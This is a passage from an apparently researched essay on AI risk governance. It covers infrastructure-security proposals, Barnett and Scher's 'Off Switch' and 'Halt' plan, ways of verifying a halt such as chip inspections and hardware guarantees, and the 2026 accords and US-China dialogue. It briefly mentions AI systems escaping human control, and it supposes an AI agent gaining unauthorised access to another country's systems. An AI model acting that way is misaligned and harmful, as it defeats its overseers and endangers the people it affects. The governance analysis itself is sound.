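Ammann's most ambitious example would protect people from engineered diseases. It starts with the check mentioned earlier, in which software predicts whether a protein could help a virus enter human cells. Used alone, this check would also block useful drugs and some gene therapies. She therefore combines it with a second defence:

1. Software flags every DNA fragment that codes for a potentially dangerous protein.
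2. Researchers, with a good deal of automation, develop an antibody that neutralises each flagged protein and store the design in a database.
3. Synthesis machines refuse to make the fragments for which no antibody works.
4. Monitoring stations look for the flagged fragments in samples from the environment.
5. If one turns up, clinics make the matching antibody on the spot.

She calls the result a "civilisational immune system". She acknowledges that it is too hard for current technology and that her account isn't detailed enough to be convincing. She offers it partly as an illustration.

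Blocking the synthesis of dangerous DNA requires much wider coverage than making antibodies does. Blocking synthesis resembles the one-breach case, because a determined attacker will look for the one machine that doesn't screen orders. If 95% of machines block dangerous orders, accidents and careless orders become much rarer, but this may only delay the attacker. Antibodies help even with partial coverage. If half of all clinics can make them, roughly half of the patients can get them, and treating those patients may also slow the spread.

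The antibodies make the plan more robust than screening alone, but they depend on a fast response. A disease that spreads widely before the monitoring stations detect it could overwhelm the clinics, even if the right design is already in the database.

The plan could work as a pivotal process, since DNA companies, laboratories, health services and governments would each carry out part of it. Several parts would be useful even if the others failed. For example, antibody production near patients could also help against natural diseases.

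### Restraint or speed

Ammann's third and fourth steps depend on how people react to being safer. A government that is not dealing with blackouts has more time to negotiate about AI, but it may also feel less need to. Better defences might also prevent a limited attack that would do no lasting harm but could persuade governments to act. The time gained may therefore go unused. Protecting power stations is still worthwhile, because nobody can make sure that the first serious attack will be limited.

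Developers might respond to better infrastructure by moving faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that they release five dangerous systems over some period, each with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If better infrastructure halves the risk from each release to 2%, but developers then feel safe enough to release ten such systems in the same period, the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, again about 18%.

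A full offset like this seems unlikely. Competition, more than confidence in the water supply, probably determines how fast AI companies release their models. But GSAI is also meant to make it possible to use AI systems that would otherwise be too dangerous. If it succeeds, these systems become more valuable, and companies have more reason to build them. Ammann hopes instead that GSAI will give developers less reason to avoid safety work, because engineers can reuse a world model and a specification with many AI systems, which lowers the cost of safety per system. That could make careful development cheaper without slowing it down.

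The effect of securing infrastructure on relations between states depends on which infrastructure is secured. If a state's hospitals and power grid are hard to attack, it has less to fear from a surprise attack and less reason to strike first. Securing AI data centres may instead make relations less stable, because it weakens the threat of sabotage that is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Planners who do not rely on that threat may still welcome secure data centres, because a dangerous model would be harder to steal.

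### Other uses of the money

In December 2026, Haigh recommended that organisations disconnect systems that do not need the internet, fix flaws within hours, use passkeys instead of passwords, test their backups, and make sure they can isolate a compromised system while keeping essential services running. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he admitted that none of this advice is new. Much of it is cheaper than rewriting software with proofs.

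In the 20-site example, suppose that a funder can either verify one of the two remaining sites or pay for ordinary measures at both, which would halve each site's chance of a breach. Verifying one site reduces the risk of a one-breach disaster from 75% to 50%. The ordinary measures reduce it to 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, so they are the better choice at first. But if AI attackers improve until each site is again as easy to breach as before, the risk returns to 75%, whereas with one site verified it would still be 50%, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

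This is close to Ammann's reason for preferring verification. AI systems that find bugs help attackers as much as defenders. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion from the Mythos results that defenders must now spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Ammann thinks verified software could end this contest because attackers would have no bugs to find. She may be right about a small, important component, but the contest would continue for a whole company, with its passwords, suppliers and misconfigured routers.

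Conventional security already receives much more money than verification. The UK government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects received £22 million. A funder could conclude that an extra £1 million would go further in verification because it is neglected. But many organisations have not taken basic security steps, so giving them the money might prevent more attacks.

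Another option is to protect the AI developers themselves. One commenter under Ammann's post objected that improving software security is "not really an AI safety agenda", but later allowed that it could be part of one. Another replied that even a laboratory with a trustworthy AI system could fail if a hostile state stole a copy and used it against the laboratory's plans. Securing every leading laboratory is more realistic than securing every power station and waterworks, because there are far fewer laboratories. But securing them would not protect anyone from a dangerous system that its developer releases on purpose.

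Ammann wants a portfolio of methods, and does not claim that GSAI is always the best use of money. With a portfolio, some protection would be ready whenever dangerous systems arrive. Since nobody knows when that will be, it makes sense to pay for basic measures now and for verification of the components that many sites share.

### Pivotal work and useful work

Ammann claims only that securing infrastructure makes a pivotal process more likely, which is a much weaker claim than calling the work itself pivotal. Invented figures can illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that a pivotal process needs ten years without a disaster that derails it, and that there is a 5% chance of such a disaster each year. The chance of getting those ten years is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If secure infrastructure lowers the yearly risk to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%.

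Ten years without a disaster would not guarantee that the process succeeds. If it has a 20% chance of success when no disaster occurs, securing infrastructure raises its overall chance from about 12% to about 15%. Three percentage points would be an excellent result for a research programme, but it is well short of the change involved in Arbital's examples of pivotal events. If the process had only a 1% chance without a disaster, the same work would add about a seventh of a percentage point. The benefit to the process is proportional to the chance that somebody is carrying out a process that can work.

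Arbital's guarded definition also warns against counting one more input to a large pool as pivotal, and cybersecurity is a very large pool. Verification has a better claim to being pivotal than most inputs if it achieves something the others cannot, such as a component that stays secure however good attackers become. Another team that finds and fixes bugs has a much weaker claim, even if it prevents more attacks this year.

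A funder who wants to justify a verified firewall for water companies as part of a pivotal process would first have to name the disaster it prevents, and show that attackers could not cause the same disaster with a stolen password. The funder would then have to say how many sites need the firewall before the risk falls much, and who will pay for the last ones. Next, the funder would have to describe the process, including who takes part, what outcome the participants are working towards, how long they need, and why such a disaster would stop them. Finally, the funder would have to compare the firewall's benefit with what the same money could do for backups, basic security or the protection of AI laboratories.

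Even without the part about the pivotal process, the proposal may be a good way to protect the water supply, which is reason enough for a government to fund it. Ammann's post does not name a process either. It comes closest with an agreement among rivals on limits for AI development, which each could check without trusting the others.

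## Agreements to slow or halt AI development, and how they are checked

An agreement among rivals to limit AI development is the most concrete candidate for a pivotal process, because it has a definite outcome (nobody builds dangerous AI while the limit holds) and needs a fairly short list of governments and companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes how such an agreement might come about. In 2017 MIRI had expected a single well-run project to end the acute risk period. Barnett and Scher, who speak for their team and not for all of MIRI, want governments to end it together.

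### The Off Switch and the Halt

Barnett and Scher distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, from a "Halt", a global moratorium that uses this machinery. They don't think there is enough political will for a Halt yet, so they mainly ask governments to build the Off Switch. Governments that doubt AI will escape human control might still want it, because its monitoring would also help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

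The plan has roughly six steps:

1. *Common understanding.* Decision makers in the main countries come to accept that they may one day need to stop. Barnett and Scher consider this the hardest step.
2. *Monitoring and restriction.* Governments find out where the important AI chips are, learn to detect forbidden work, and give some authority the legal power to shut it down. The switch could have several levels, such as a short stop or a ban on certain kinds of work.
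3. *Emergency response.* If an AI system has already escaped, governments deal with that first. They can skip this step if they stop in time.
4. *A short pause.* This lasts months to years. If the United States has a large lead, it could pause alone and negotiate while the lead lasts. Otherwise China has to pause at the same time.
5. *A long moratorium.* This may last decades and has to cover the whole world. Narrow AI systems for medicine and similar work could continue, and governments might allow one closely watched international project.
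6. *Resumption.* Development resumes once people have "justified confidence" that it will not cause a catastrophe.

The last step is the least developed. Barnett and Scher say that researchers lack even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence. Until somebody finds one, a moratorium only delays the danger, so it needs a separate plan for using the time. They suggest safety research, other approaches to building AI, and ways of increasing human intelligence.

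The switch also has to be ready before dangerous models spread. If a developer publishes such a model, thousands of people may have copies on machines that no government knows about. The paper doesn't specify how widely models would have to spread to make the switch useless.

Agreements to slow or halt AI development have only weak precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But by the time anyone has to give up AI, it is likely to be far more profitable than those weapons or chemicals were, and the data centres needed for dangerous work also have many harmless uses.

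### The alternatives to a Halt

Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three other scenarios. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to suppress all competing projects. "Light-Touch" resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", states hold each other back by threatening to attack each other's projects. The paper rates the risks as follows:

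| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The National Project is close to a pivotal act, since one government would end the race alone. It requires the US to keep its lead, avoid war, align a superintelligence and then not abuse its power. The Halt doesn't require most of these things, but it does require cooperation on a scale that governments have rarely managed.

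These ratings are the authors' own judgments, and they assume each scenario happens as described. A Halt that works has a low risk of war almost by definition. A government choosing a policy needs to know the risk of *attempting* a Halt, which includes the chance that it fails and leads to one of the other three scenarios. The ratings also depend on the authors' belief that alignment may take decades. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy would give the National Project a much lower risk of losing control, though not a lower risk of war.

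### Why rivals need assurance

Suppose two states would both rather stop than race, because a race might destroy even the winner. Each might still race if it suspects the other of cheating. The payoffs below are invented. The first state's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| What the states do | Without checking | With reliable checking |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
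| First keeps it, second breaks it | 0, 8 | 4, 6 |
| First breaks it, second keeps it | 8, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Both break it | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Without checking, a state that keeps the limit while its rival breaks it discovers the cheating too late and gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival complies, keeping the limit is worth 10*p* on average, and breaking it is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Keeping it is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Each state also knows that its rival is making the same calculation, which gives it another reason to doubt that the rival will comply.

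Reliable checking changes the two middle rows. The honest state notices the violation early and resumes its own work, so it loses less and the cheater gains less. Keeping the limit is now better whenever *p* is above 20%, even if the states trust each other no more than before.

Some leaders may prefer winning to a mutual limit. As with threats of sabotage, the more they value winning, the more likely detection has to be to deter them. Suppose a mutual limit is worth 10 to a state, breaking it undetected is worth 12 instead of 8, and being caught is worth 6. Cheating on a compliant rival is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above one third. If leaders value winning at 60, that chance has to be above about 93%.

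All this assumes that an honest state can restart AI development quickly. If it has closed its laboratories and its researchers have moved to other jobs, early warning helps it much less.

### What inspectors can learn from chips

Training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips. Large numbers of them are hard to hide and easy to count, and only a few companies can make them, so most proposals for checking an agreement start with chips. Barnett and Scher warn, however, that states may eventually develop their own supply.

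Inspectors can visit a declared data centre and count its chips without any new technology. Showing that there are no undeclared chips is much harder, because some may be in military facilities that no government would open to a rival. Trackers on the chips could help if owners couldn't disable them.

Governments already restrict where new chips go. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a US rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the US. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using these chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. The rule gives China no information about American projects. Similar controls could support a mutual limit on AI development, but only if they applied to both sides.

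Inspectors can put an upper bound on the size of a training run without seeing any code. Suppose an agreement forbids runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. A building with 1,000 chips would need at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit. If inspectors require a full stop every 100 days and can make sure nobody resumes a stopped run, no single run in that building can exceed the limit. But four such buildings working together could reach it in 29 days, so inspectors also have to check the connections between buildings.

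A limit on training runs may miss dangerous work, because developers can make an existing model more capable with comparatively little further training or by letting it use more computing power for each answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats which of these activities to monitor as an open question.

Inspectors might measure chips' power use or restrict the connections between them to find out what the chips are being used for. With more access, a cloud provider could run software that distinguishes forbidden training from ordinary use. Barnett and Scher ask which differences between the two would be hard to fake, but do not claim to know.

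Inspectors may need to check only a small random sample of chips if a violation would have to use many of them. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and inspectors check 300 at random with a test that always recognises forbidden work. If a secret run uses 1,000 of the chips, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sampling is much less useful when violations can be small. If the run needs only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 26%.

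### Checks built into hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, would use hardware to do some of the checking that inspectors would otherwise do. A second processor would monitor what an AI chip does and check it against a set of rules, and a protective enclosure would make both hard to tamper with. The rules can be changed, so governments could agree on a new limit without replacing all the chips.

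A flexHEG chip could confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the model or its data. This matters because neither states nor companies will show rivals their best algorithms. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher listed flexHEG among the tools that could become available. Even if it works, chips sold earlier will not have it, so inspectors would need other methods for those chips until they wear out.

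The hardest problem may be trusting the chip itself. If American companies design it, China has to worry about a hidden backdoor that lets the US switch off Chinese data centres or evade its own limits. Publishing the design would help, but, as with verified controllers, it would not prove that the factory built the chip to that design.

Cryptography offers another way to verify compliance without revealing secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Such proofs already exist for smaller computations, but producing one usually takes far more computing power than the computation itself, which makes them impractical for the largest training runs.

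A cheaper method would have the developer log the training run in many short segments and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the contents but makes later changes detectable. The inspectors would then choose segments at random to be rerun on a computer that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. This would show that the log is accurate for the run it describes but would not rule out other runs, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips.

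Checks also have to be fast enough. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to do something forbidden after deciding to break the agreement. Detecting a violation and responding to it must together take less time than that. If breakout takes 12 months, detection 4 and a response 6, the agreement has two months to spare. If better algorithms shorten breakout to 8 months, the same inspections are too slow, even though they still detect every violation.

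### Amodei's three steps

In 2026 several people with power over AI development began to say that it should slow down. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July. A letter can gather support for a slower pace, but it binds nobody. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside AI companies.
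2. The industry coordinates the pace of progress.
3. Countries cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of a slowdown. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

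Two companies had therefore promised to let outside evaluators watch them, but those promises did not commit either company to slow down. The evaluators could still provide assurance, because a company that knows what its rival is building has less reason to imagine the worst. A later agreement on pace would also need people inside the companies who can see whether they keep it. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when competition gets harder, which is when rivals most need it. The first step also does nothing about developers in other countries.

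### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
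- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an external auditor who assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). At the signing, Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

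The accord became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials met the companies and set deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards in place, and they will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

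If the companies meet these dates, auditors will check whether each company's controls work as intended. The accord doesn't limit what a company may build or how fast, so nobody will check whether it should be building the model. Nvidia's signature is also less useful than it looks, because the accord covers the models that companies train and deploy and places no obligations on Nvidia as the seller of chips to almost everyone else.

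According to the text, it may make sense to write the four layers into law. Auditors with legal access and common standards could later check compliance with a limit, which would give the US a small part of an Off Switch. The US would still need someone with the legal power to stop a project, and the stalled AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of that power.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

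Also in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The next exchange will take place by November according to the American statement, and in November according to the Chinese one.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him on keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should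 not take major military action on its own.

Neither leader announced a way to check this, and it would be very hard to check. A weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

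The incident channel also needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the other country. If such an agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning could keep China from treating the shutdown as an American attack.

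This would help with emergencies, the third step of the Off Switch plan, and regular talks might help with the first. But each government would learn only what the other chose to report, so neither could use the channel to check that the other was keeping to a limit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He points out that China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep racing.

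The steps taken in 2026 could become parts of a pivotal process. By early December, however, no company or government had agreed through them to limit the capabilities of its AI systems, and such a limit is the most important part. The November chip rule also shows that the US was still trying to stay ahead of China while it talked about shared risks.

### Secret projects and better algorithms

A state could sign an agreement and continue developing AI in secret by stockpiling chips beforehand, hiding a data centre in a military base, or building its own chip factories. Supporters can answer that checking doesn't have to be perfect. A secret project has to escape detection by inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and prevent leaks by its own staff, for as long as it takes to build a dangerous system, and hiding slows the work. If one kind of monitoring raises suspicion, inspectors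 can use more expensive checks, such as visiting the site or going through its logs.

Inspecting data centres works well while dangerous AI needs tens of thousands of chips, but it works less well as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After ten years, it would need about 100. Inspectors who could count a few hundred data centres would then have to watch ordinary offices, and eventually perhaps people's gaming computers.

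Barnett and Scher give several reasons why progress might slow during a Halt. New ideas may get harder to find, and researchers without large computers may be unable to test them. Governments could also keep important algorithms secret, discourage research that lowers the need for chips, and pay experts to work on something else. As a precedent, Barnett and Scher cite the effort to keep former Soviet scientists away from nuclear weapons work.

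Some of these measures would probably help, but they are harder to enforce than limits on chips because a person can memorize an algorithm and take it abroad. One of the most important unknowns is therefore how fast algorithms improve when researchers have little computing power. A Halt based on chips may last ten years but not thirty, so it is urgent to use that time well.

### Who controls the switch

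Whoever can shut down every large AI project has enormous power. A government might use it against foreign competitors or political opponents, or exempt its own projects. Given this danger, Barnett and Scher give their preferred scenario a medium risk of a harmful permanent regime.

They reply that a treaty with the same rules for everyone is less dangerous than the alternatives, since a US National Project would concentrate power in one government and its superintelligence. This is persuasive to people who agree that somebody will have to control AI development anyway, but less so to those who think many competing developers could keep each other in check.

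Dividing control of the switch among several states helps, but how well it works depends on how many must agree. If chips run only while all five states keep renewing a permit, any one of them can shut down everyone's AI by refusing. If the chips run until all five agree to stop them, any one state can prevent a Halt. Requiring three of five avoids both problems, although three allies could then use the switch against the other two. The number of votes required could also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so that a one-week stop needs fewer votes than a ten-year one.

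Governments could also use inspection tools to spy on companies and citizens. Checks that reveal only whether somebody has broken a rule would reduce this risk, but they still need the most development.

### The cost of waiting

A Halt would delay any benefits of advanced AI. Trump opposes global rules partly for this reason, and the paper itself lists slower benefits among the drawbacks. If unrestricted AI would produce medicines that save a million lives a year, a Halt that delayed them by ten years would result in ten million preventable deaths. That is about 0.125% of everyone now alive, so a Halt that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points would, in expectation, save more lives than the delay lost. If the delay led to 100 million deaths, the Halt would have to lower the risk by about 1.25 points.

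The benefits lost by slowing or halting AI development could be much smaller in practice, because work on narrow AI systems for biology and medicine could continue. Barnett and Scher also suggest sharing the benefits of permitted AI with the countries that take part, which would give poorer countries a reason to join.

People who see almost no chance that advanced AI will kill everyone will still think a Halt sacrifices too much, and the calculation gives them no reason to change their minds. They could more easily accept an unused Off Switch. For people who fear extinction, the calculation depends on whether developers comply with the Halt. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue in secret, the world loses the medicines and may end up in more danger than before.
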